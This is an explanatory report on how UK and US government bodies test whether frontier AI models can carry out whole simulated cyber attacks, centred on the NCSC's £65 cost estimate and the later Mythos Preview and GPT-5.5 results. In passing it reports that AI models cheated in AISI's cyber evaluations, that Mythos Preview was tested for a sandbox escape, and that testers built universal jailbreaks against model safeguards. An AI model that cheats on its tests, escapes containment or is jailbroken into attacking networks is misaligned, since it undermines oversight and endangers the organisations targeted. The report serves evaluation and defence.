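# Government assessments of whether frontier AI can carry out end-to-end cyber attacks

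## End-to-end cyber attacks and the government bodies that test for them

An end-to-end cyber attack is an intrusion that covers every stage, from exploring a network to reaching the attacker's final goal. Such attacks have needed skilled people, and a shortage of them has limited the number of attacks. Since 2023, government bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested whether frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, can carry out these attacks instead. The testers give a model a simulated target, let it run commands, and publish how often it succeeds and sometimes how much the attempt costs.

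### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose an intruder wants to steal a company's customer database. The first stage is reconnaissance, which means finding out which machines and software the company runs and who works there. The intruder then needs initial access, the first entry into the network, perhaps through a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw in an internet-facing system. This usually brings only an ordinary user's rights, so the intruder tries to gain more privileges, ideally an administrator's. The database is probably on another machine, so the intruder moves from one computer to the next, using the passwords and clues found on each and doing more reconnaissance along the way. The last stage is carrying out the attack's goal, in this case copying the records out. Other attacks might aim to encrypt files for ransom or stop a factory.

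The names and number of the stages vary. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from two schemes that defenders already use. The defence company Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain has seven stages, most of which concern getting in and establishing a foothold. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of methods that real attackers have used, sorted by purpose, with a separate category for movement between machines. The DeepMind team then looks for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers, and assesses the time, effort and knowledge each requires. They think the main danger of AI is that it could suddenly and sharply reduce those requirements. On that argument, a model could matter without completing a whole attack, since a human could do the rest, but a model that can complete a whole attack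 also removes the need for the human's skill.

Completing every stage of an attack in sequence is much harder than completing any one of them, partly because each step is another chance to fail. The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, has 32 steps. A model with a 95% chance of success at each step and no retries would finish about 19% of the time; at 90% per step, it would finish about 3% of the time. Real agents can retry, so this calculation overstates the effect of failed steps, but it leaves out other difficulties. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Ghanem (2025) notes that agents must also back out of dead ends and remember a weakness found in one part of a network to use it in another. A document on one machine may describe the layout of a different part of the network, with nothing to mark it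 as important. A single-stage puzzle removes most of this uncertainty because the solver knows that there is a flaw and roughly where to look.

### The NCSC, AISI and CAISI

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses intelligence to assess what attackers are doing and advises others on how to defend themselves. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists some of the NCSC's services for businesses: free guidance and training, an Early Warning service, and Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme covering protection against the most common attacks. In *Securing the age of AI*, an interview published by BCS, the professional body for computing, GCHQ says responsibility within government for AI safety testing lies largely with the AI Security Institute. The NCSC works with the institute on cyber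 security.

That institute (AISI, or UK AISI) is a government research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It gathers evidence by experimenting on models, while the NCSC does so by watching attackers. Developers voluntarily give the institute access to their models, often before release. Ghanem describes the time available for testing as short, which is one reason the institute committed early to tests that a computer can run and mark.

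The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) recorded the plan to reform it under the new name. Like AISI, it runs tests, and it does so under voluntary agreements with developers. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reported that it added these three partners in May 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to conduct unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it coordinates with bodies including the defence department and the intelligence agencies. The centre also assesses the models of America's adversaries and has an explicit duty to represent US interests abroad, which is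 relevant when reading its reports on Chinese models.

The name on that page is CAISI's latest. The US government has begun to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the change covers the whole federal government, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). CAISI's assessments from summer 2026 and earlier use the older name.

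AISI and CAISI sometimes test a model together. They did so in November 2024, when both were still called "safety institutes", and again in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the second test, of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### How an AI agent works in a test

A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, see the results and continue. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe this cycle in their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning, then proposes an action. The scaffold turns that into a command, runs it in an isolated virtual environment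 and adds the output to the record. The cycle repeats until the model reaches the goal or uses up its allowance. The tools resemble a human tester's: a command line with standard security programs, a Python interpreter, a file editor, and software for taking compiled programs apart. AISI's instructions could be as brief as the address of the target and a request to find what was hidden there.

Evaluators now usually set the allowance in tokens, which are short pieces of text. The token budget caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Long attempts use tokens quickly because the growing record goes back to the model at every step. In 2024 the US institute instead stopped its agents after 100 messages. By April 2026 AISI was allowing 2.5 million tokens for its easier puzzles, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for simulated networks. In a post listed in UK AISI's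 *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute reports that raising the cap changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast frontier AI appears to be improving, so a success rate means little without the token budget.

The scaffold also affects the score. UK AISI staff spent two weeks improving one, and the same underlying model then scored almost 10 percentage points higher on a set of cyber tasks. UK AISI also found that its best scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. A low score may therefore reflect the evaluators' budget and software as much as the model, and someone with more time could get better results from the same model.

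Publications also differ in how they count successes. The 2024 joint report mostly gives "Pass@10", the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten tries, while AISI's later figures are mostly averages over all tries. A model that solves a task on one try in five has an average success rate of 20%, but an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. Pass@10 may be the more relevant number for an attacker who can try again unnoticed, but the average is the better guide when a failed attempt alerts the victim.

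Most of these tests also remove the safeguards that come with a commercial model. Developers train their models to refuse malicious requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. A model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it, so leaving the safeguards on would make capability harder to measure. UK AISI has developers' cyber filters disabled "to best assess the maximum capability of models", and calls such choices common practice in the field. Testing without safeguards also matters for security because attackers may be able to bypass them. By late 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats safeguards across many kinds of malicious request, for every system it had tested. Users can also cheaply strip the refusal training from an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

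Still, the effort needed to get past safeguards varies greatly. Expert testers needed more than seven hours to get past one model's safeguards, although that test concerned biology, where developers have built their strongest defences. Tests of what a model can do without safeguards don't show what an ordinary customer could get the public version to do.

### From chat questions to cyber ranges

UK AISI has changed its methods as models improved. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which it published in April 2026, describes how it began with chat-based probing in 2023, then added capture-the-flag tasks, and later simulated multi-step attacks. The older methods stayed in use.

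In chat-based probing, an expert plays an attacker of modest skill, tells the model the desired effect, and asks it to explain the steps. The expert then asks for more detail wherever the answers look worrying. This is quick and can reveal things that nobody thought to build a test for. But it gives only an impression, as Ghanem says, and good advice in a conversation doesn't prove that the model could act on it.

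A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle, solved by finding a hidden piece of text called the "flag". People compete to solve these puzzles, so the public ones come with a record of human performance. Their solutions are also published and may be in a model's training data, so AISI commissioned private tasks as well. In 2024 its set had 47 tasks, 32 of them private; by the spring of 2026 it had 95, with the advanced ones built with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

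The tasks fall into four tiers of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Reviewers assign the tier by judging what skill a person would need. In the 2024 joint report, a technical non-expert is someone like a software engineer with little or no security knowledge, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, a practitioner has three to ten, and an expert is a veteran. AISI's trends report of December 2025 uses different boundaries, equating apprentice level with less than one year of experience and expert level with ten or more. The 2024 report also warns that the tasks may not resemble what people at each level do at work, so solving an expert-level task doesn't necessarily mean that a model could do an expert's job.

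Marking is easy because a computer only has to check whether the model has produced the right text. But the check gives no credit for nearly solving a puzzle, and it does not distinguish honest solutions from shortcuts. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Ghanem lists further gaps in the format: most puzzles run only on Linux, let every machine reach every other, contain few false trails, and have nobody watching for an intruder. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly complain that AI cyber tests in general concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect how well a model can avoid detection or keep its access.

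A cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks, fills some of these gaps. UK AISI builds its ranges from many virtual machines, which can run different operating systems and sit behind firewalls, with clues scattered among them. Evaluators can count how many steps an agent completes, so a failed attempt still yields information. They can also check for effects other than finding a flag, such as whether the agent disrupted simulated industrial equipment. The institute has published some of its software for building both formats, and its *Inspect Cyber* recommends verifying that each task is solvable, so that a broken task isn't mistaken for a model's failure.

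Ranges have also left out much of what a real attacker faces. In early 2025 they began after initial access, because AISI assumed that an attacker had already found one of the many ways in. Ghanem also talked then about including defensive monitoring, but in April 2026 UK AISI said that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Success on such a range shows that a model can get through a vulnerable network when nobody is trying to stop it.

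### The record before 2026

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reported that by May 2024 they could solve more than half of a set of public puzzles aimed at high-school students. In November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of 29 non-expert tasks and 36% of 14 apprentice tasks, where a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries.

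In the same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found all the devices in one apprentice-level network task and, with a human tester helping it understand the task, drew up a correct plan, but could not carry it out. On a harder task, it consistently identified two of three weaknesses but made no progress on the most important part, even with hints.

In March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues published a test of an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges spread across the stages of an attack. The model solved 12 challenges but none of the 12 hardest, and they judged it incapable of an end-to-end attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a small, fast model, so the result probably understates what the best models available that spring could do.

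No model that UK AISI tested completed an expert-level task before April 2025. By the end of the year, the best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, and the length of cyber task that models could complete unaided, which AISI calls their time horizon, was growing steeply. Models progressed more slowly on chained attacks. In December 2025, AISI published results for the first three of nine flags in one of its ranges, each attempted separately. Models were increasingly able to capture the easiest of the three but seldom captured the other two.

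## The NCSC's £65 estimate and the simulated network behind it

On 30 March 2026 the NCSC estimated the cost of an attack run by AI in a post titled "Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI". AISI had tested seven models on a 32-step attack against The Last Ones, its simulated company network, and none finished it. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed about half of the steps, at a cost of roughly £65 per attempt. The best model 18 months earlier had completed fewer than two steps.

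Paul J and Alan Steer wrote the post as a collaboration between the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had recently published research on how well models attack simulated networks, and its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces the joint post as covering "the other side of this equation", meaning defence. Most of the post is therefore advice for defenders. The £65 figure appears in the part on why they need that advice now, and Paul J and Steer draw a strong conclusion from it, that money increasingly limits attackers more than expertise does. Whether the figure supports this depends on how hard the simulated network was to attack and what the £65 bought.

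### The Last Ones

UK AISI built The Last Ones as a first step towards measuring whether a model can chain dozens of actions across several machines and separate parts of a network. The attack runs from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network.

AISI makes the task easier than a real intrusion. The model starts with initial access to a small network with weak security. AISI also tells the model to attack, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or decide whether the victim is worth attacking.

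The AI Security Institute also deliberately planted a route through The Last Ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts this with a later, hardened network that has no planted route. Planting a route guarantees that the task is solvable and lets the designers divide the attack into numbered steps. But it also means that a model never wastes effort, as a real intruder may, on a network that has no way through or whose only way through depends on a flaw nobody has discovered. Many company networks do contain a chain of weaknesses leading to an administrator's account, but tests on The Last Ones can't show how many.

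Finally, like AISI's other ranges at the time, The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model can probe every machine at full speed, try things that would look absurd to a security team, and start again when they fail. In a monitored company, the same behaviour might get the intrusion stopped within the first few steps.

AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, although some older models ran only to 10 million. It scores each run by the number of steps the model completes and averages the scores over several runs. A chart in AISI's April 2026 post plots this average against tokens used, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best and lines marking the most important milestones.

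When the NCSC post came out, a human expert was estimated to need about 14 hours for the whole attack. In April UK AISI put the figure at 20 hours, without commenting on the change. The average step therefore takes an expert 26 or 37 minutes, depending on the estimate. Individual steps must vary a good deal around that average, since listing the machines on a network is quick and reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program may be slow. So a model that has completed 16 steps may have done more than half of the expert's work, or much less.

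The change from 14 to 20 hours shows how uncertain these numbers are. Both are estimates of how long the attack would take, and neither comes with a published timing of people doing it. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI had timings of human experts for just over a third of the tasks in its suite of shorter, self-contained puzzles, and relied for the others on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. An estimate for a 32-step attack has more room for error than one for a single puzzle.

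How much damage an intruder can do after completing half the steps depends on their goal. Encrypting every machine in a company may require the administrator rights that come only at the end, while an intruder who wants a particular set of passwords may have them long before then.

### How far Claude Opus 4.6 got

Summaries of the NCSC post disagree about how many steps Opus 4.6 completed. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of unsigned notes that quote the post, gives averages of 9.8 steps in ordinary runs and 15.6 with extended processing time, and 22 steps in the best single run. *Frontier AI Powers Offensive Cyber Ops at Scale*, another unsigned summary, gives 18 steps, or 56%. UK AISI itself reported an average of 16 steps in April, which is 15.6 rounded to a whole number. The figure of 18 matches none of the reported results and may be an error, since the same sentence of the summary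 mentions a gap of 18 months.

In long runs, Opus 4.6 completed an average of just under 16 of the 32 steps (49%), but its success rate for the whole attack was 0%.

The other headline number, the sixfold gain in 18 months, fits the ordinary runs better than the long ones. The earlier model completed fewer than two steps. Dividing Opus 4.6's average of 9.8 steps in the ordinary runs by six gives about 1.6, but dividing its 15.6 in the long runs gives 2.6, which is too many. The sixfold figure therefore probably compares the two models on the same budget, which is fairer, but "half the steps" and "six times better" would then describe different sets of runs.

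AISI's April chart covers nine models. Two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, came out too late for the NCSC post, and the other seven are presumably the ones the post covers. The oldest is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which AISI ran only up to 10 million tokens. The ordinary runs were therefore probably capped at 10 million tokens, and "extended processing time" probably meant the 100 million budget. If so, Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps with ten times as many tokens.

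Older models would have gained less from the extra tokens. In an experiment described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular each gave a selection of their own cyber tasks to newer and older models, with much larger token budgets than usual. The older models tended to level off because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released in November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Part of the progress between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 is therefore an ability to keep working productively, which a test capped at 10 million tokens doesn't measure.

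The results for Opus 4.6 also suggest that some of the later steps are considerably harder than the early ones, or that the model tended to run out of tokens before it got to them. If a run had the same chance of getting past every step, that chance would have to be about 95% for the model to average 15.6 steps out of 32. Roughly a third of its runs would then get beyond step 22, but its best run ended there. AISI's April average for Opus 4.6 rests on ten runs. If the 22-step run was the best of those ten, equal difficulty would give only about a 2% chance that none of them would get past step 22.

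AISI also tested the models on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, where the target is an industrial control system, the equipment that runs a physical process such as a factory line. The models did much worse on this network. The newest were the first to make any consistent progress, and in some cases they found approaches that the designers hadn't anticipated. These approaches reflect well on the models, but counting planned steps works less well as a score when a model takes a different route.

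### What £65 pays for

The £65 is the cost of using the model for one full attempt, at March 2026 prices. No Opus 4.6 run reached the goal, so each would normally have used its whole token budget. If that budget was 100 million tokens, a million tokens cost about 65 pence. The rate is low because most of the tokens come from resending the run's record to the model at every step, and developers charge much less for text the model has just processed.

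The estimate of about £65 for one attempt on The Last Ones is credible because it is in line with what testers paid elsewhere. The AI Security Institute spent an average of about $10 per run, and never more than $60, on its puzzles with a 50-million-token limit. Irregular paid under $1 for its easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the harder ones, and close to $100 for a few. Runs end early when a puzzle is solved, which probably keeps those averages down.

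However, an attacker would have other costs. They would have to write or obtain a working scaffold and find servers to run it on, ideally ones that investigators can't trace. Preparation often fails because accounts get closed, stolen passwords are out of date, or a promising victim may have nothing worth taking. AISI gave its models initial access, but a criminal has to buy it or break in. People must still choose the victims, judge whether the stolen data is valuable, negotiate any ransom, and launder the proceeds, and whoever does the laundering will want a share.

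AISI usually tests models with their safeguards disabled, but a criminal using Opus 4.6 would also need a way past them that kept working for tens of millions of tokens. They could instead use an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove. But the £65 and the 16 steps are both for Opus 4.6, and the March results don't show that an open-weight model could have done as well for the same money.

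Some of these costs could easily exceed the computing bill. If an attacker pays £500 for a working login, for example, cheaper tokens would barely reduce the total cost. It would matter much more whether AI could also gain access to the network.

There is some evidence that money is replacing expertise as the limit on attackers. Extra processing time reliably improved the results and required no more skill from the person running the model. Someone who knew nothing about networks could have raised Opus 4.6's average from 9.8 steps to 15.6 by paying for more tokens. Extra spending helped earlier models much less. But AISI's staff had already supplied the access, the scaffold and a vulnerable target, and an amateur would struggle with those parts of the job.

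In March, spending more had not produced a completed attack, and a crude extrapolation suggests that doing so would have been expensive. The AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate on its puzzles. If steps on The Last Ones followed a similar rule, with every tenfold increase in the budget adding another 5.8 steps, Opus 4.6 would need about 670 times the budget, or some £44,000 per attempt, to raise its average from 15.6 steps to 32. Nobody has tested this, and the true curve could flatten or jump. Still, the estimate suggests that the quickest way to finish the attack was to wait for a better model, and Claude Mythos Preview did finish it in April.

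### Cost per attempt and cost per success

The £65 is the computing cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An attacker who wants a completed intrusion cares more about the total spent on all attempts up to and including the one that works. Irregular has proposed this measure, which it calls "cost per success", for judging whether an attack makes economic sense. Testers calculate it from their results by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes.

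It can also be worked out in advance from the success rate. Call the cost per attempt *c* and the probability of success *p*, and suppose that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next try. The attacker pays *c* for the first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the attacker is back where they started, facing the same expected bill as before. So the expected cost *E* satisfies

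*E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*,

which simplifies to

*E* = *c* ÷ *p*.

At £65 per attempt and a 20% success rate, the expected cost per success is £65 ÷ 0.2, or £325. This is an average, and an unlucky attacker could pay much more. Five attempts would cost £325, and there is a 33% chance that all of them would fail. To be 95% sure of at least one success, the attacker would have to budget for 14 attempts, or £910.

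The cost per solve is a smaller number that covers only the run that reaches the goal. A successful run may stop before using all its tokens, while a failed run usually uses them all. If failed runs cost £65 and successful ones £40, an attacker with a 20% success rate pays on average for four failures and one success, a total of £300. Publishing only the £40 cost per solve would make the attack look more than seven times cheaper than it is.

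Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, so its true success rate, *p*, is unknown, and dividing £65 by the observed rate of zero gives no answer. Ten failures rule out high success rates but don't prove that the model could never succeed. The chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is below 5% for any *p* above about 26%, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. Dividing £65 by 0.26 gives about £250, a reasonable minimum for the cost of a success. There is no maximum, because the results are also compatible with a success rate of one in a thousand, or zero.

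| Assumed success rate | Expected cost per success | Chance of ten failures in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £130 | 0.1% |
| 26% | £250 | 5% |
| 10% | £650 | 35% |
| 5% | £1,300 | 60% |
| 1% | £6,500 | 90% |
| 0.1% | £65,000 | 99% |

As the table shows, ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Rates of 10% and 0.1% both fit the evidence, yet the attack would be a hundred times more expensive at the lower rate. The AI Security Institute acknowledges the same problem in its experiments with larger budgets, where it had enough runs to show that success rates rise with the budget but too few to measure those rates precisely. The best run completed 22 steps and still did not come within nine steps of the end, which is a reason to think the true rate for Opus 4.6 was well below 26%, though how far below is guesswork.

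The unknown success rate matters when comparing the model's cost with that of human labour. Suppose that a skilled attacker charges £50 an hour and always succeeds. On the 14-hour estimate, the human would cost £700, and the model, at £65 an attempt, would be cheaper only if it succeeded more than 9.3% of the time. On the 20-hour estimate, the human would cost £1,000 and the break-even rate would fall to 6.5%. The March results don't show whether Opus 4.6 exceeded either rate, so it might have been cheaper than the human, more expensive or no use at all. The roughly tenfold difference between £65 and £700 applies only if the model always succeeds.

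The assumption that attempts are independent also favours the attacker. It is roughly right on AISI's range, because the institute can reset the network and the model has no memory of its last try. Even there, one step may require something the model cannot do, in which case every attempt fails at that step and repetition wastes money.

In a real company, a failed attempt can affect the next one. The victim may notice, reset the stolen password and start watching more closely. The attacker then has to pay for initial access again, which can make up most of the total cost. Suppose the login costs £500, as before, and the success rate is 20%, so the attacker needs five attempts on average. If the login still works after every failure, the attacker pays for it once and the expected total is £325 + £500 = £825. If the victim notices every failure and resets the password, each attempt costs £565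 and the expected total is £2,825, even though the model, its price and its success rate are the same.

The token budget also affects the cost per success. With a very small budget, a model rarely succeeds, so the cost per success is high. As the budget grows, successes become more common and the cost per success falls. Eventually that cost rises again, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

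The budget with the highest success rate does not necessarily have the lowest cost per success. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, the smaller budget would take 40 million tokens per success and the larger one 167 million. An attacker who could fail unnoticed would do better with many short attempts, but one who expected to lose access after the first failure would pay more for one longer run. Some tasks cannot be solved by any number of short attempts. The Last Ones seemed to be one of these in March, when even the longest runs failed to complete it.

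### The weaknesses in the March models

Paul J and Steer listed several reasons why the models fell short. The first is that they lost track of what they were doing over long operations. This is partly because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and a run of 100 million tokens produces far more. For its experiments with larger budgets, AISI used a tool that compacts the history so that more of it fits. Any such compression may drop a detail that matters later, such as a password from an early machine that gives access much further into the attack.

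The models also lacked specialist knowledge. Their performance dropped sharply in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography and writing malicious software. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* links this to a shortage of training data on these subjects. A model that can't do reverse engineering loses a few marks on a set of separate puzzles, but in a 32-step attack it may never reach the steps after the one that needs that skill.

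The models also had trouble with operations that required several processes to run at once. The same model with the same budget could do very differently from one run to the next, as the gap between the 15.6-step average and the 22-step best run suggests. This inconsistency makes any single attempt less dangerous, but someone willing to pay for twenty attempts will probably see a few that go much better than average.

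The last weakness is that the models' activity generated noticeable security alerts, so a company with effective monitoring could expect to detect them. This is probably the most useful finding for defenders, but the March test didn't reward stealth, so it doesn't show whether the models were unable to avoid detection or had no reason to try. If they were unable to, monitoring would protect companies until more skilful models arrived. If they weren't trying, an attacker might get a quieter intrusion by asking for one, though the attack might be slower and use more tokens.

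Paul J and Steer wrote that these limits "aren't permanent barriers", and that modest increases in processing time, or a human working alongside the model, could bring substantial gains. AISI's score is for a model working alone. A person who could supply the missing step of reverse engineering might get well past 16 steps with the same £65 of computing. The score may therefore understate what a competent criminal could do with Opus 4.6, although the easy target inflates it.

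### "Shape the battlefield"

The post's case for optimism is that defenders can "shape the battlefield", which attackers can't do. A company decides how its network is laid out, who may use which machine, and what gets recorded, and an intruder has to cope with whatever is there. Defenders can also share what they learn more openly and more widely across borders than criminals can. Defenders also need to catch an intruder only once, so the intruder has to stay hidden the whole time.

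That last claim reverses an old saying in computer security, that the attacker has to be right only once and the defender every time. Both are true, but of different stages of an intrusion. One mistake by the defender may be enough to let the attacker in, but the attacker then has to take many actions on unfamiliar machines, any of which could reveal the intrusion. The Last Ones covers only this second stage, where the defender has the advantage if someone is monitoring the network.

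Each extra step in an attack adds a chance of being detected as well as a chance of failing. If each of 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm that led someone to intervene, about 81% of attacks would be caught before the end. At 10% per step, it would be 97%. These percentages are invented, since the March test didn't measure the chance of detection. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a company that misses one suspicious action may well miss the next for the same reason. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it before the attack is finished, and software that works through the night doesn't leave a security team much time.

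Paul J and Steer describe three ways AI could help with this. One is hardening, which means removing weaknesses before anyone can exploit them. AI tools can scan systems continuously, map the routes an attacker might take and, in early demonstrations, write and apply repairs. Examples include Google's CodeMender, OpenAI's Codex Security, and a challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Last Ones also measures the ability to find routes through a network, so models that do better on the test would also be better tools for defenders, who could use them first on their own systems.

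AI can also sort through alerts and connect small signs from different records, which might reveal slow intrusions that never set off a conventional alarm. However, analysts may come to rely too heavily on judgments they can't inspect. Some organisations are exploring systems that block traffic or cut off accounts without waiting for a person. These systems respond to break-ins faster, but a wrong decision could disrupt a business more than the attack would have.

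The argument that defenders have an advantage is convincing as a description of what they could do. It is a reasonable inference from how networks and monitoring work, and it fits the finding that the models were noisy. But AISI did not test these models on a defended network, so the £65 test neither confirmed nor contradicted the argument, and there is no defended-network result to compare with the 16 steps. UK AISI acknowledged this limit in April, when it said it could not tell whether a newer and more capable model would be able to attack well-defended systems.

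Paul J and Steer also say that the advantage can disappear. Attackers may adopt AI faster or use it better. Defensive AI tools can themselves be insecure and give an intruder another way in. And a company with poor records gives its AI tools little to analyse. They write that AI "won't compensate for weak security foundations", so they first recommend ordinary measures: an accurate list of the organisation's machines and software, tight control over who can access what, secure configuration, and thorough logging. The government gave businesses similar advice in the open letter that techUK covered, telling them to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones.

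These measures would make The Last Ones harder to attack. Tighter access controls would block some movement between machines, better configuration would remove some of the planted weaknesses, and logging would give somebody a chance to notice the intruder's activity. The £65 estimate would not apply to a network with all of them. The companies most like The Last Ones are small ones that have taken none of these measures, and Paul J and Steer expect AI to increase attacks on such "soft" targets sooner than on hard ones. The defender's advantage is weakest at these companies because, without logs or anyone to read them, they will not notice even a noisy intruder.

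## The first models to complete a whole simulated attack

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. UK AISI reported that month that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the NCSC's March post, had averaged 16 steps and never finished.

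The averages make the improvement look more even across runs than it was. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, not much more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview probably got stuck in much the same part of the attack as Opus 4.6, but it could finish the attack when it got past that part.

The weaknesses in AISI's ranges are ordinary. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the developer's account of how it tested the model) lists unpatched software, misconfigurations and reused login details. A model succeeds by finding these and linking them across machines. Discovering a flaw that nobody knows about is a different skill, and Mythos Preview's record there was mixed. Companies using it found thousands of serious software flaws, but Anthropic's system card describes an outside test in which the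 model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs.

### GPT-5.5

Later in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, and its reported score rose with each publication. OpenAI's system card reports one success in ten attempts. AISI's evaluation at the end of the month reported two, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI's May post reported three without explaining the change. AISI may have repeated the test or used another version of the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes a May chart with a line for "GPT-5.5-Cyber", which could be that other version.

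The same model could also produce counts of one, two and three by chance alone. Because a single success might be a fluke, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a puzzle as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent attempts. GPT-5.5 had two successes by the end of April.

CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI's system card summarises the results. The model beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks and at finding vulnerabilities. But CAISI's experts, who also tested it by hand, saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, which never finished AISI's range. A marginal improvement can still make a model much more likely to finish a long attack, because small gains at each step compound. With 32 equally hard steps and no retries, raising the chance of success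 at each step from 92% to 95% would raise the completion rate from 7% to 19%.

Far more people could use GPT-5.5 than Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted its model to about 50 companies, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT and sold access to developers, as The Decoder points out. The public version had safeguards, but AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

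### The newer Mythos Preview and Cooling Tower

In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during the model's development). The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

The companies with access to Mythos Preview were using the newer checkpoint, so the AI Security Institute's April results understated what their version could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the public disagreement about the model to this difference between versions. People who thought it was no better than GPT-5.5 were often relying on tests of the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The institute warned that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what the best AI can do. An assessment made before release may therefore be out of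 date by the time customers get the model, even though the name is the same.

Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system, has seven steps. It includes an ordinary IT network of office computers and servers, the kind an intruder often has to cross to reach the controllers and sensors that run a factory or power station. Having fewer steps doesn't necessarily make an attack easier, because the designers decide what counts as a step, and models finished the 32-step attack first.

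GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, before they could attack the industrial equipment. Their scores therefore don't measure how much they knew about industrial controllers. UK AISI said that Mythos Preview's failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Anthropic's system card gives more weight to a failure on what appears to be the same range, treating it as a limit on how much the model had improved. That is reasonable for end-to-end attacks, since an intruder stuck in the office network cannot damage the plant. But the failure is not evidence that the industrial equipment itself would be hard for a model to attack. The three successes in May are better evidence, and they suggest that at least one model could complete the industrial part of an attack, in one simulated plant with nobody defending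 it.

### How the token budget affects the scores

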